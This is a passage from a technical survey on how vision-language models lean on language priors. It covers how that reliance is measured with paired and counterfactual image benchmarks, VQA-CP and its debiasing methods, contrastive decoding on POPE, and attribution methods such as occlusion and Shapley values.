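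*NaturalBench* tested whether bias towards one answer was lowering the models' scores. It compared the probabilities a model gave to the two possible answers, then moved the threshold between them so that the model had to choose a different answer for each image. GPT-4o's pair accuracy rose from 65.0% to 94.0%, and its group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6% after a similar adjustment. Chance accuracy also rises, from 25% to 50% for pairs and from one in 16 to one in six for groups, but these increases are much too small to explain the improvement. The image seems to have moved the model's probabilities in the right direction, though often not far enough to change its answer. Because the adjustment uses the fact that the answers differ, it is useful for diagnosis but does not give a fair score.

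The pairing prevented GPT-3.5 from succeeding without seeing the images. After being trained on the text of half the sets, it scored no better than chance on the other half, although the same procedure had worked well on six older benchmarks.

But the way they chose the images probably makes some models score lower than they would on ordinary photographs, because the pairs are ones that CLIP confuses and many of the models tested use a CLIP image encoder. VQA v2 has a milder version of this problem. Goyal and colleagues picked neighbours using VGGNet, which also supplied the image features for two of the three models they tested that take images as input. The third, the challenge winner, used a different network and lost slightly less accuracy than the others on the balanced test.

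### Questions without a partner

In VQA v2, workers could not find a suitable partner image for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object a question asked about was too small for the similar photographs to include it. In other cases, the usual answer was almost always right. For a question about the colour of a banana, workers had to find a banana that wasn't yellow among 24 photographs, and for "Is the woman flying?" the whole collection may not contain a suitable photograph. The unpaired questions therefore include many of those with the strongest priors, for which a paired test would be most useful.

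In about 9% of cases, the ten new workers' most common answer matched the original answer. The worker who chose the photograph may have made a mistake, or people may have disagreed about what it showed.

These gaps raise the maximum score a blind program can get. Of every 100 original questions, 22 have no partner, and a perfect guesser could get all of them right. The other 78 become pairs. If 9% of the pairs, about seven, have the same answer for both images, the guesser could get all 14 of those items right. It could also get one item right in each of the other 71 pairs. Its total would be 107 correct answers out of 178 items, or 60%, if we count only the most common answer as correct. The best sighted model in 2016 scored 59.14%, so its item accuracy alone doesn't rule out very good guessing, though a real blind model reached only 43.01%.

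### Images that contradict general knowledge

When no suitable photograph exists for the second image in a pair, researchers can create one. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLMBias, a test built mostly from familiar subjects with one detail changed, such as an ostrich with three legs, an Adidas shoe with four stripes and a chessboard with one piece missing. The test has 464 distinct pictures, each at three sizes, for 1,392 images in total. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

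Vo and colleagues first tested five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) on 66 unaltered images. All five identified every subject and gave every count correctly. The next table shows their average results on the main test. The last column gives the bias rate, the share of all replies that matched the answer expected from prior knowledge.

| Task | Accuracy | Bias rate |
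|---|---|---|
| Legs of animals with one leg too many | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Parts of altered logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Stars or stripes on altered flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Pieces on altered chess and xiangqi boards | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Rows or columns of altered game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Original and altered optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Shapes in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.44% | 43.45% |
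| Average | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The average is a little misleading, because the illusions are yes/no questions and half of them are unaltered. Without the illusions, average accuracy is 11.4%. The grids also differ from the other tasks, because their pattern comes from the surrounding cells rather than from general knowledge.

The illusions also show why it is a mistake to average scores across the two members of a pair. Vo and colleagues describe the models as performing at random chance on the illusions, and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.61%. But it scored 92.17% on the original illusions and 5.05% on versions altered to reverse the right answer, so it was mostly repeating the well-known answer. Its pair accuracy can't have been above about 5%, because a pair counts only if both answers are right. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better on the altered versions (65.91%) than on the originals (42.68%).

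Newer models do better. Vo and colleagues later tested Grok-4, which averaged 17.71%, and GPT-5, which averaged 30.72% and scored 84.72% on the chess pieces. Both averages are approximate because each model's listed score for game boards is identical to its score for grids, which looks like a copying error. *SABRE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% on VLMBias. That score may include the test's separate yes/no questions, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier averages, but the improvement is large.

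The same model scored 22.3% on SABRE-Prior, a new set of 600 automatically generated images. A low score is expected, because the researchers designed their stress tests to find the blind spots of current models. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 82.3% and 90.0% on two older yes/no tests that also use images contradicting general knowledge, so results on one set of such images seem to be a poor guide to results on another.

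### When models follow the image too readily

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2025) found almost the opposite of what VLMBias found. Its dataset, Visual CounterFact, has 575 recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and 877 images with reversed sizes, such as a fly bigger than a strawberry. Each has a normal counterpart. The paper tested three models with about seven billion parameters each: LLaVA-Next, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro.

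When the question was about "this" object, the models scored 82–94% on the altered images, only slightly below their 82–98% on the normal ones. Many of the remaining colour errors were disagreements over similar shades, such as gold and orange. The models had more trouble when the question was about "most" objects of that kind, for which the right answer is the usual one. They often described the picture when they should have relied on general knowledge. On colour questions of this type, they scored 84–87% with a normal image but 38–47% with a recoloured one. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on size questions fell from 96.64% to 23.15%.

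The two studies probably got different results because they changed different things. A new colour covers the whole object, while an extra leg is a small detail that a model has to locate and count. The white backgrounds that Golovanevsky and colleagues used may also have contributed. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the backgrounds in VLMBias, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%.

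How much VLMs rely on priors rather than images depends on the task, so VLMBias does not show that they generally favor priors. A test needs both kinds of question to measure this reliance.

### Traces of editing

An editing program may leave a smudge where it added a leg. The smudge might confuse a model that would have counted a real fifth leg correctly. Or a model could learn that smudged pictures have unusual answers and answer "five" without counting. The limit on blind programs does not prevent this, because the clue is in the image.

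Inspecting the images by hand removes the worst of them. Vo and colleagues edited each animal four times and kept only images that clearly showed the intended number of legs. They also checked whether models did better on images made by a generator from the same company as the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the usual number of legs for every animal, even though another Gemini model had made the images.

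The better evidence comes from images with no traces of editing. Vo and colleagues drew the flags and game boards with code, and average accuracy was still only 9.25% on the flags and 2.26% on the boards. For photographs, a good control is to edit both images in each pair, for instance by recolouring one red strawberry blue and another a slightly different red. The colour half of Visual CounterFact pairs normal images from the web with recoloured ones, so traces of editing could in principle distinguish the two.

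Predictable changes create a similar problem. Every altered animal in VLMBias has one extra leg, and 68 of the 91 are mammals, so a program that always answered "five" would score 75% on them. Vo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two labelled examples, one with four legs and one with five, along with a hint that the next animal had an unusual number. Its accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, but part of that gain could have come from guessing "five". A test that included normal animals, and warned only that some animals may be unusual, would show whether the model was counting.

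### Whether the picture is hard to read

Unusual images might simply be harder to perceive, for people as well as models. Vo and colleagues tested this by showing the animal images to 78 people for a limited time.

| Viewing time | Right on normal animals | Right on altered animals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 93.33% | 50.00% |
| 0.5 seconds | 98.75% | 70.00% |
| 1 second | 97.86% | 82.86% |
| 2 seconds | 100.00% | 93.75% |

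The altered animals were harder to judge at a glance, but two seconds was enough for most people, so the pictures probably weren't ambiguous. The comparison with models isn't quite fair, though. People chose from a list of options, and half of the ten animals each person saw were altered, so they could learn to expect extra legs. A model presumably answers each question without seeing the others.

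Some models could also read the pictures. Moondream-2B, a small model that counts by marking each object's location, scored 74.36% on the animal questions, and Molmo-72B scored 90.11% on those for which it marked locations. Vo and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on one model's image features could tell four legs from five, although the model itself could not.

These results show that the images contain enough information, but not that priors caused the other models' errors. The high bias rate for animals is weaker evidence of priors than it looks, because a model that overlooks one of a dog's five legs will also answer "four". The flags help separate the two explanations, because half have an element added and half have one removed. A model that overlooks elements would give the usual number only when one was added. But the overall bias rate was 88.92%, so the models must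 have given the usual number for at least 77.8% of the flags with an element removed, which undercounting can't explain.

Another control strengthens the prior without changing the part of the image that the question asks about. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name above each image, average accuracy fell by 4.5 points. When they put the name in the question instead, o4-mini's accuracy on the chess pieces fell from 44.10% to 15.62%. The pieces were no harder to see, so the extra errors must come from the name.

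Difficulty in counting still explains some of the failures. Removing the background reduced the bias rate by 40.6 points but raised accuracy by only 21.1. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27% of replies, so many replies that no longer followed the prior were still wrong. Better tests make it easier to distinguish counting errors from reliance on the prior. *CounterCount*, for example, marks the image region containing the evidence for each count, and criticises a similar test, CDH-Bench, for including ambiguous images.

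Vo and colleagues also showed the models each normal animal beside its altered version and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The right answer was always "no", which the models gave only 11.76% of the time. A general tendency to answer "yes" could have produced the same result, so the test also needs pairs of different pictures with equal numbers of legs.

### When the prior deserves trust

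If a photograph seems to show a dog with five legs, the most likely explanation is that one of the legs belongs to another dog. Suppose that one dog photograph in 10,000 shows a five-legged dog, and that a viewer counts five legs in 95% of those photographs and in 1% of the others. Out of a million photographs, the viewer will count five legs correctly in 95 and wrongly in 9,999. A viewer who counts five should therefore answer "four", which will be right in 99% of such cases. In a test where half the dogs have five legs, the same viewer should answer "five" after counting five.

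A model that gives the usual number may be making a sensible judgement about ordinary photographs rather than ignoring the image. Researchers can test this by telling the model what kind of answer they want. Vo and colleagues instructed models to answer only from what was visible and not to assume anything from prior knowledge. This raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking the models to check their answers raised it by 2.7. If the models had counted correctly but then given the usual number anyway, these prompts should have helped more.

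With the two examples and the hint about an unusual number of legs, o4-mini's bias rate on the animals fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, so it had largely stopped giving the usual number. But its accuracy was still only 8.30%. Nearly four in five of its replies were wrong in some other way, so relying on prior knowledge can't have been its only problem.

Varying the clarity of the evidence provides another check, because someone who weighs a prior sensibly should rely on it less as the picture improves. People did this in the timed test, where the share of their replies that matched the usual number fell from 34% at 0.2 seconds to 5% at two seconds. Tripling the width of the images raised the models' average accuracy only from 15.43% to 18.28%, although enlarging a picture may add little detail.

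A stronger version of this check lets the model zoom and crop. In ChatGPT, o4-mini could use such tools but did so on only 29.66% of the questions. Its overall accuracy was 25.08%, compared with 23.18% without them. It scored 51.59% on the questions where it used them, though some of that higher score may reflect which questions it chose to use them on.

A test can also include separate questions about what the picture appears to show and what is probably true. For the dog photograph, "it looks like five, but one may belong to another dog" is a better reply than either number alone, but it would get no credit under a scoring rule that accepts only "5".

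## Changing the usual answer between training and test

Matched pairs stop priors from helping. Researchers can also make priors harmful by training a model on data where a question has one usual answer and testing it on data where the usual answer is different. This change should lower the score of a model that learned the usual answers much more than that of a model that learned to read pictures.

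The best-known test of this kind is VQA-CP ("visual question answering under changing priors"), which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2018). It only reorganises existing pictures and questions. Version 1 uses the original VQA dataset, and version 2 uses VQA v2, the dataset of paired photographs.

### How VQA-CP divides the questions

The researchers pooled the old training and validation questions and grouped those with the same opening words and the same correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in one group if both answers are "white", but a "What color is the dog?" question with the answer "black" is in another. They then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set.

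The researchers assigned groups according to the words they contained rather than at random. They put a group in the test set, listed any words in its opening and answer that the training set did not yet cover, and added to training the unassigned group that covered the most words on the list. They repeated this until the test set had about a third of the data, then put everything else in training. In version 2, 99% of the distinct words in the test questions also occur in the training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers. So the training data usually includes "black" as an answer, but not as the answer to a question that starts "What color is the".

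The table compares models trained and tested on VQA v2 with the same designs trained and tested on VQA-CP v2.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CP v2, yes/no only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening | 32.06% | 8.76% | 19.36% |
| Question only | 43.01% | 15.95% | 35.09% |
| Similar design, with the image | 51.61% | 19.73% | 34.25% |
| NMN, which assembles a network to suit each question | 51.62% | 27.47% | 38.94% |
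| SAN, which gives more weight to relevant image regions | 52.02% | 24.96% | 38.35% |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 59.71% | 36.33% | 41.01% |

The first row would be zero on VQA-CP if people always agreed on the answer, but the scoring also gives credit for answers that only some of them gave. SAN lost 27.06 points, exactly as many as the model that never received an image. Even MCB did worse than random guessing on yes/no questions, so it must have been following a prior that was now wrong. Its accuracy fell much less on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers, from 51.76% to 40.57%.

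The training and test photographs come from the same collection, so harder pictures are unlikely to explain the drops in accuracy. But the training data are extremely one-sided. For questions that begin "Is this person", for example, all those answered "yes" may be in training and all those answered "no" in the test. A model can then answer those training questions perfectly without using the picture. Its failure on the test shows that it learned the usual answer, but not that it would have ignored the picture if trained on more varied examples.

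### Training alongside a question-only model

Researchers responded to VQA-CP with many methods for making models rely less on priors. Some, such as HINT and SCR, use records of which image regions people found relevant. Others add a second model that receives only the question, so that it learns the prior rather than the main model doing so.

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, took the second approach. Their main model gives each answer a score f(v,q), based on the image v and the question q. A question-only branch produces another number for each answer, b(q), and the sigmoid function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. During training, they multiply the two:

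training score = f(v,q) × σ(b(q))

They adjust the main model according to the error in this combined score. If the question alone is enough to predict the right answer, the branch raises that answer's score, so the error is small and the main model learns little from the example. If the branch favours a wrong answer, the error is large and the main model learns more. After training, they remove the branch and use f(v,q) alone.

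In the paper's example, most bananas in the training data are yellow. The branch reduces the loss, a measure of the model's error, from 0.22 to 0.06 for a picture of yellow bananas, and increases it from 0.69 to 1.20 for green ones. As a result, the loss for green bananas goes from about three times the loss for yellow bananas to 20 times.

| Questions | Ordinary training | RUBi |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2, all | 38.46% | 47.11% |
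| Yes/no | 42.85% | 68.65% |
| Number | 12.81% | 20.28% |
| Other | 43.20% | 43.18% |
| VQA v2, all | 63.10% | 61.16% |

The whole improvement came from yes/no and number questions. Cadene and colleagues also compared the regions the model weighted most heavily with those people had marked as relevant. The correlation rose only from 0.431 to 0.443, so there is little sign that the model used different parts of the picture. Simply sampling the training questions so that every answer was equally common after each opening raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 to 42.11%, a gain over 40% as large as RUBi's.

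### Subtracting the question's direct effect

RUBi discards its question-only branch after training. Counterfactual VQA, the method that Niu and colleagues proposed, keeps the branch and uses it to correct each answer. It has three sources of evidence for an answer: the question alone (z_q), the image alone (z_v), and the two together (z_k). One version combines them like this:

full score = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k)

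The method then subtracts the score from the question alone, with a learned constant c, the same for every answer, in place of each missing part:

corrected score = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k) − log σ(z_q + 2c)

In causal terms, this subtracts the question's direct effect from the total effect and leaves the indirect effect, which depends on the image. In the invented example below, the picture shows green bananas and c is zero.

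| Answer | z_q | z_v + z_k | Full score | Question-only score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Green | −1 | 3 | −0.13 | −1.31 | 1.19 |

"Yellow" has the higher full score, but "green" wins after the correction because the image supports it.

The formula can also overcorrect. If the bananas are yellow, and the image adds 3 to "yellow" and only 0.2 to "green", the corrected scores are 0.05 for "yellow" and 0.14 for "green". The model gives the wrong answer despite much stronger visual evidence for the right one, because a log σ score can't rise above zero and the score for "yellow" was already close to zero without the image. A good model would avoid this mistake by lowering the score of "green" when it received a picture of yellow bananas, but the formula still favours answers that were unlikely to begin with.

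In Niu and colleagues' own runs, this version raised one model's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 37.09% to 55.05%. Accuracy rose from 41.39% to 90.61% on yes/no questions, but only from 41.60% to 45.61% on "other" questions. The results depended heavily on what replaced the missing inputs. Overall accuracy was 38.06% when the replacement values were based on how often each answer appeared in training, instead of being the same constant for every answer.

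### High scores from reversed guesses

A program could score about 90% on yes/no questions without any perception, so a score that high doesn't establish that a model's perception has improved. Teney and colleagues (2020) built several such programs in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. They describe VQA-CP as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

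The simplest program counts how often each answer followed a question's opening words in training, then picks an answer at random, giving rarer answers a proportionally higher chance. Another gives the second choice of an ordinary trained model. A third method, closer to the published ones, trains a model on extra copies of the questions with random images attached, and penalises it for giving the original answers to them. The table includes the strongest setting of this method and, for comparison, RUBi. The second column gives accuracy on 8,000 questions that the researchers held out from the training half, where the usual answers had not changed.

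| Method | Held-out training questions | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 64.73% | 38.82% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% |
| Reversed random guesses | 24.35% | 31.81% | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% |
| Second choice of an ordinary model | 30.90% | 40.61% | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% |
| Training with random images | 54.24% | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% |
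| RUBi | Not reported | 47.11% | 68.65% | 20.28% | 43.18% |

The reversed guesser used only the opening words of each question and ignored the image, yet it beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. It works because answers that are common in VQA-CP's training set tend to be rare in its test set, and vice versa. Teney and colleagues argue that most published methods exploited this reversal, whether or not their designers intended it.

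VQA-CP came without a validation set, so many researchers made the problem worse by using the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. This tends to select whichever settings reverse the answers by the right amount. It also defeats the purpose of the test, which is to simulate conditions that nobody knows in advance.

Researchers usually checked that their methods still worked on ordinary data by training a new copy on VQA v2. Its answers are much better balanced, so a method that reverses the usual answer has little to reverse. On this check, training with random images appeared to lower accuracy by only 2.7 points (59.93% to 57.24%). When the researchers tested the copy trained on VQA-CP with held-out questions from its training half, accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

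Counterfactual VQA came out after this critique, and Niu and colleagues reported held-out results for it. The version that scored 90.61% on the test's yes/no questions scored 66.24% on held-out ones. A model that uses the pictures has no obvious reason to be 24 points better when the answers are unusual, so much of that test score probably came from reversal. A milder version, which multiplies the three sources of evidence and uses a different base model, scored 79.09% on held-out yes/no questions and 74.81% on the test's. Its overall held-out accuracy was 65.47%, about the same as the ordinary model of the same basic design in the table. Its overall test accuracy of 49.74% is therefore better evidence of a real improvement than the other version's 55.05%.

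Teney and colleagues still consider VQA-CP useful and suggest how to use it:

- Test one trained model, with the same settings, on both the test half and the held-out training questions.
- Concentrate on "other" questions, which have too many plausible answers for reversed guessing to work.
- Tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, and average small gains over several training runs.
- Check that a correction has more effect when it is stronger.

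Some methods still improve accuracy under these checks. One, called unshuffling, divides the training data into subsets with different biases. When researchers trained and tested only on "other" questions, it raised test accuracy from 43.33% to 48.06%, while held-out accuracy fell by less than a point. For future tests, Teney and colleagues recommend using several kinds and degrees of change between training and test, and including counterfactual examples.

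### Avoiding the usual answer is not grounding

Suppose 80% of the bananas in a training set are yellow and 20% are green, and the test set reverses these proportions. Here is how three programs would do.

| Program | Questions like those in training | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yellow" | 80% | 20% |
| Always answers "green" | 20% | 80% |
| Reads the colour correctly 70% of the time | 70% | 70% |

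A program can disagree with the prior every time without basing its answers on the image. The program that always answers "green" appears to be the best at perceiving colour if we look only at the reversed test, but it would give the same answer if someone swapped the green bananas for yellow ones.

The underlying problem is that P(A|Q), the distribution of answers given the question, is still lopsided in the reversed test, although it favours a different answer. Matched pairs avoid this problem. Averaging the two columns of the table has a similar effect, giving each constant program 50% and the program that reads colours 70%.

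VQA-CP also changes only the link between a question's opening words and its answer. A model could avoid relying on that link and still rely on other priors. For example, it might infer a surfboard from a beach, because the training and test sets contain the same kinds of photograph.

### Comparing a model with its own blind output

Counterfactual VQA needs a specially trained question-only branch. A current VLM can supply its own estimate of the prior by answering without the image. Shin (2026), in *BTS*, tested whether subtracting this blind output makes answers more accurate. At each step of a reply, the method runs the model with and without the image and combines the scores for each possible next token:

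new score = (1 + α) × score with image − α × score without image

The number α sets the strength of the correction. When α is 1, the method ranks answers by the square of their probability with the image, divided by their probability without it. Suppose a model is asked whether there is a fork on a table. Without the image, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.30. With the image, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The new scores are 0.43 for "yes" (0.55² ÷ 0.70) and 0.68 for "no" (0.45² ÷ 0.30), so the answer changes to "no".

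The image made "no" more likely, but if the model's probabilities were accurate, "yes" would still be right in 55% of such cases, so changing the answer would reduce accuracy. The subtraction helps only if the model gives too much weight to its prior.

Shin tested the method on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Half the correct answers are "yes". The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,400 questions in each of POPE's three parts, which differ in how the absent objects were chosen. The last column shows the results when the subtracted output came from a noisy version of the image instead.

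| Absent objects | Ordinary output | Blind output subtracted | Noisy-image output subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.17% | 88.42% | 87.50% |
| Common in the dataset | 86.29% | 86.92% | 84.54% |
| Often found with objects in the picture | 83.58% | 84.50% | 80.71% |

Only the gain in the table's last row is clearly larger than chance after allowing for the three comparisons. The method corrected 38 answers there and made 16 correct answers wrong. On two other models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-NeXT, the gains were at most 1.2 points.

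The method did not help with longer text. When LLaVA-1.5-7B described 500 photographs, using it raised the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture from 25.7% to 28.2%. Shin suggests, but did not test, that the blind output stops being a pure prior as a description grows because it depends on the words already written, which came from the image.

The blind output was more useful for detecting mistakes than for correcting them. Shin measured how much the image raised the probability of the model's answer. In randomly chosen pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer had the smaller rise 78–81% of the time, depending on the part of POPE.

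### The same mistake on a newer test

POPE has the same weakness that Teney and colleagues found in VQA-CP. LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "yes" to only about 40% of POPE's questions about ordinary photographs, although "yes" is the correct answer to half of them. Anything that makes the model answer "yes" more often can therefore raise its score.

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) raised a model's accuracy with a correction unrelated to perception. They made the model answer "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the random part of POPE, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.6%. Subtracting the model's output for a noisy image, a well-known method for reducing the objects a model invents, raised it only to 88.6%. On another set of photographs, where the model already said "yes" too often, the noisy-image method lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

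In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used an even simpler control, shifting the balance between "yes" and "no" by the same amount for all 9,000 questions. The best shift scored 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for the ordinary output, and beat all three published correction methods they tested. A fixed shift contains no information about any particular picture, so an equal gain from a correction method is not evidence of better perception.

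Neither study tested subtracting the output a model produces with no image. In Shin's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, answers changed in both directions. On the hardest part of POPE, 22 changed to "yes" and 32 to "no", so a general push towards "yes" can't explain the gain there. Such a push may explain the gains for LLaVA-NeXT, where all 69 changed answers went from "no" to "yes" and false "yes" answers increased.

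### When the training data are unknown

VQA-CP works only if researchers control a model's training data. They can't control it for most current VLMs, because companies rarely publish the full training data and retraining on trillions of tokens would cost too much. VQA-CP has been public for years, so a current model may well have trained on questions from both halves. Its score on the test half would then be weak evidence of how it handles changed priors, because the priors would not have changed between its training and the test.

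Researchers can still re-split the data they use for fine-tuning. This shows whether a model learns a new shortcut during fine-tuning, but not which priors it learned earlier. A model that learned from the web that bananas are yellow will still have that prior even if every banana in the fine-tuning data is green.

The usual substitute is to guess the model's prior and choose images that contradict it. According to *VTK-Bench* (2026), VLind-Bench checks whether a model has the relevant common-sense knowledge and can perceive what is in the picture before testing whether it relies on the prior. These checks matter because a model that can't recognise a blue banana may answer "yellow" for reasons unrelated to a preference for the usual colour.

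Evaluators can also measure the prior from the model itself. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) found that two Gemma 3 models were less likely to complete a text correctly when their linguistic prior was stronger. The size of such an effect depends on how often the prior is wrong in the chosen examples, so it doesn't show how much priors hurt in everyday use. The model's output without an image is also an imperfect measure of the prior because, as Shin points out, the proper comparison would be with its average output over many images. The output without an image can also change with the prompt, as the difference between guess mode and mirage mode suggests.

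The advice about VQA-CP applies, with little change, to tests made of unusual images. These tests should also include ordinary images, and researchers should report the two scores separately for the same model and settings. They should also choose settings on separate questions, as Shin did, and check for overlap between datasets. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) trains a tool for measuring reliance on priors partly on VQA v2 and then tests it on POPE. Both datasets use photographs from the same collection, so the researchers removed every VQA v2 question whose photograph also appears in POPE.

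## Finding which parts of the image an answer rests on

A model that still answers well when the usual answers change may still rely on the wrong part of an image. Attribution methods are meant to identify which parts it used. They take an image, a question and an answer, and score each part of the input by how much it contributed to that answer.

### Heat maps

Researchers often display these numbers as a heat map, with the brightest colours over the parts of the image that received the most credit. Many heat maps come from gradients. The researcher picks an answer, and an algorithm works backwards through the network to calculate how quickly that answer's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. This requires the network's weights, so outsiders can't do it with most commercial models.

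Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate the use of gradients with a model that multiplies one input by a weight w₁ and another by w₂, then adds the results. The gradients are w₁ and w₂. In a deep network, the gradients also depend on the image, and they describe only the effect of small changes to it. If a model is already certain that a picture contains a dog, changing one pixel of the dog may hardly affect the score, so the gradients understate the dog's importance. A variant called integrated gradients reduces this problem by adding up the gradients at many steps between a blank image and the real one. Another variant, Grad-CAM, produces a coarser map by taking gradients at a late layer, where each value summarises a patch of the picture.

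Attention maps show the weights a network uses to mix information from different tokens. They are easy to extract but hard to interpret. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) point out in *MM-SHAP* that attention doesn't reflect a token's negative effect on a prediction, so the map can't show that a region counted against the answer.

### Occlusion

Occlusion is simpler. Researchers cover part of the image, run the model again, and use any drop in the answer's score to measure how much the answer depends on that part. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, so the method also works on commercial models.

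Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, used occlusion to compare models with people. They covered about a third of each of 200 images, in three positions, and collected descriptions from 60 people and from nine models released between 2017 and 2025. A region counted as important if covering it changed the description a lot. The newest models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made almost no mistakes in detecting or recognising objects, but they sometimes relied on different regions than people did.

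The comparison is rough because it correlates only three numbers for each image. Relying on a different region isn't necessarily a mistake, and of the five types of error in the study, it was associated with the smallest loss in description quality.

Covering one part at a time also fails when two parts contain the same evidence. If a photograph has one dog on the left and another on the right, covering either half leaves the answer to "Is there a dog?" unchanged. Both halves then get an importance score of zero, although the answer depends on at least one of them being visible.

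### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with this problem by testing each part of the input in combination with every possible set of the other parts. They come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who cooperate. Here the players are the parts of the input, and the payout is the score of the answer. If there are n parts, and v(S) is the score when the model receives only the parts in the set S, the credit for part i is:

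φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of all possible orders of adding the parts in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The second bracket is how much adding i to S raises the score. The credits for all the parts add up to the score with every part present minus the score with none.

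For the photograph of two dogs, take the question, the left half and the right half as the three parts. Suppose a model gives "yes" these probabilities:

| Parts the model receives | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| No question, with or without the image | 0% |
| The question alone | 50% |
| The question and either half | 100% |
| The question and both halves | 100% |

The three parts can be added in six orders. The left half raises the probability only when it comes after the question and before the right half, which happens in one order, and it adds 50 points there. Its credit is therefore 50/6, or 8.3 points. The right half gets the same, and the question gets the remaining 83.3 points.

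Calculating exactly how much credit each part of an image deserves for an answer requires 2ⁿ runs of the model for n parts, which is impossible when the parts are hundreds of separate tokens. Researchers therefore group pixels into larger patches and test a random sample of the possible sets of patches. As in a blind test, they also have to choose what replaces the missing parts, and the credit each part receives depends on that choice.

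### Dividing the credit between image and text

MM-SHAP uses Shapley values to estimate how much a model relies on each type of input. It adds up the absolute values of the credits for all the text tokens, does the same for the image patches, and reports each total as a share of the sum:

text share = text total / (text total + image total)

In the example with the dogs, the text share is 83% and the image share is 17%.

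Parcalabescu and Frank designed MM-SHAP to work even when a model answers wrongly. Under an accuracy-based measure such as the Perceptual Score, a model that uses the image but misreads it gets no credit for using it. On VQA v2, MM-SHAP gave the model LXMERT a text share of 51.5% and ALBEF a text share of 66.7%.

The measure can miss a model's priors, though. In one test, models had to match pictures with captions that contained numbers. LXMERT ranked the right captions above the wrong ones 69.2% of the time when the right captions had small numbers, but only 42.6% of the time when the right captions had large numbers and the wrong ones had small numbers. LXMERT was therefore probably biased towards small numbers, yet its text share hardly changed, from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank present this stability as a strength, but it also means that the text share didn't reflect the bias.

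In a later paper, *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) applied MM-SHAP to four VLMs that generate text. On 100 questions from VQA v2, the text shares ranged from 85% for mPLUG-Owl3 to 97% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. The invented model above uses the image perfectly well with a text share of 83%, so these figures don't establish that the four models nearly ignored the images. The question gets most of the credit because no model can answer a question it hasn't received.

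Another result suggests that the text share is a poor measure of reliance on priors. The share rose slightly on a balanced version of the dataset GQA, where priors should be less useful. Parcalabescu and Frank call the rise consistent with the stronger biases in the original dataset, but those biases should have made the share fall on the balanced version. Comparisons within one model are probably more informative. The same four models had text shares 1 to 30 points lower when explaining their answers than when giving them.

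*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) separates the effect of each input alone from the effect of having both. For the photograph of the dogs, adding the image alone has no effect, adding the question alone raises the probability of "yes" by 50 points, and the remaining 50 points require both. This breakdown describes the model better than a text share of 83%. The method replaces missing inputs with counterfactual ones instead of blanks, so its results depend on how researchers choose the replacements.

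### Credit for moving towards the prior

MM-SHAP ignores whether a part of the input supported an answer or counted against it. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* keeps the direction of each part's effect, but measures it relative to the answer the model gives from the text alone. A part gets positive credit if it moves the model's answer towards this text-only answer, and negative credit if it moves the answer away. The paper combines these credits into a score for language prior bias, which is high when the text moves the model towards the text-only answer and the image does little to counter it.

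The researchers tested nine VLMs on pictures that contradict common sense. Of the tenth of answers with the lowest bias scores, 96% were right, compared with 15% of the tenth with the highest. This relationship is partly built into the test. The statements conflict with common sense, so the text-only answer and answers close to it are usually wrong. The score was much less useful on ordinary photographs. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 63–64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

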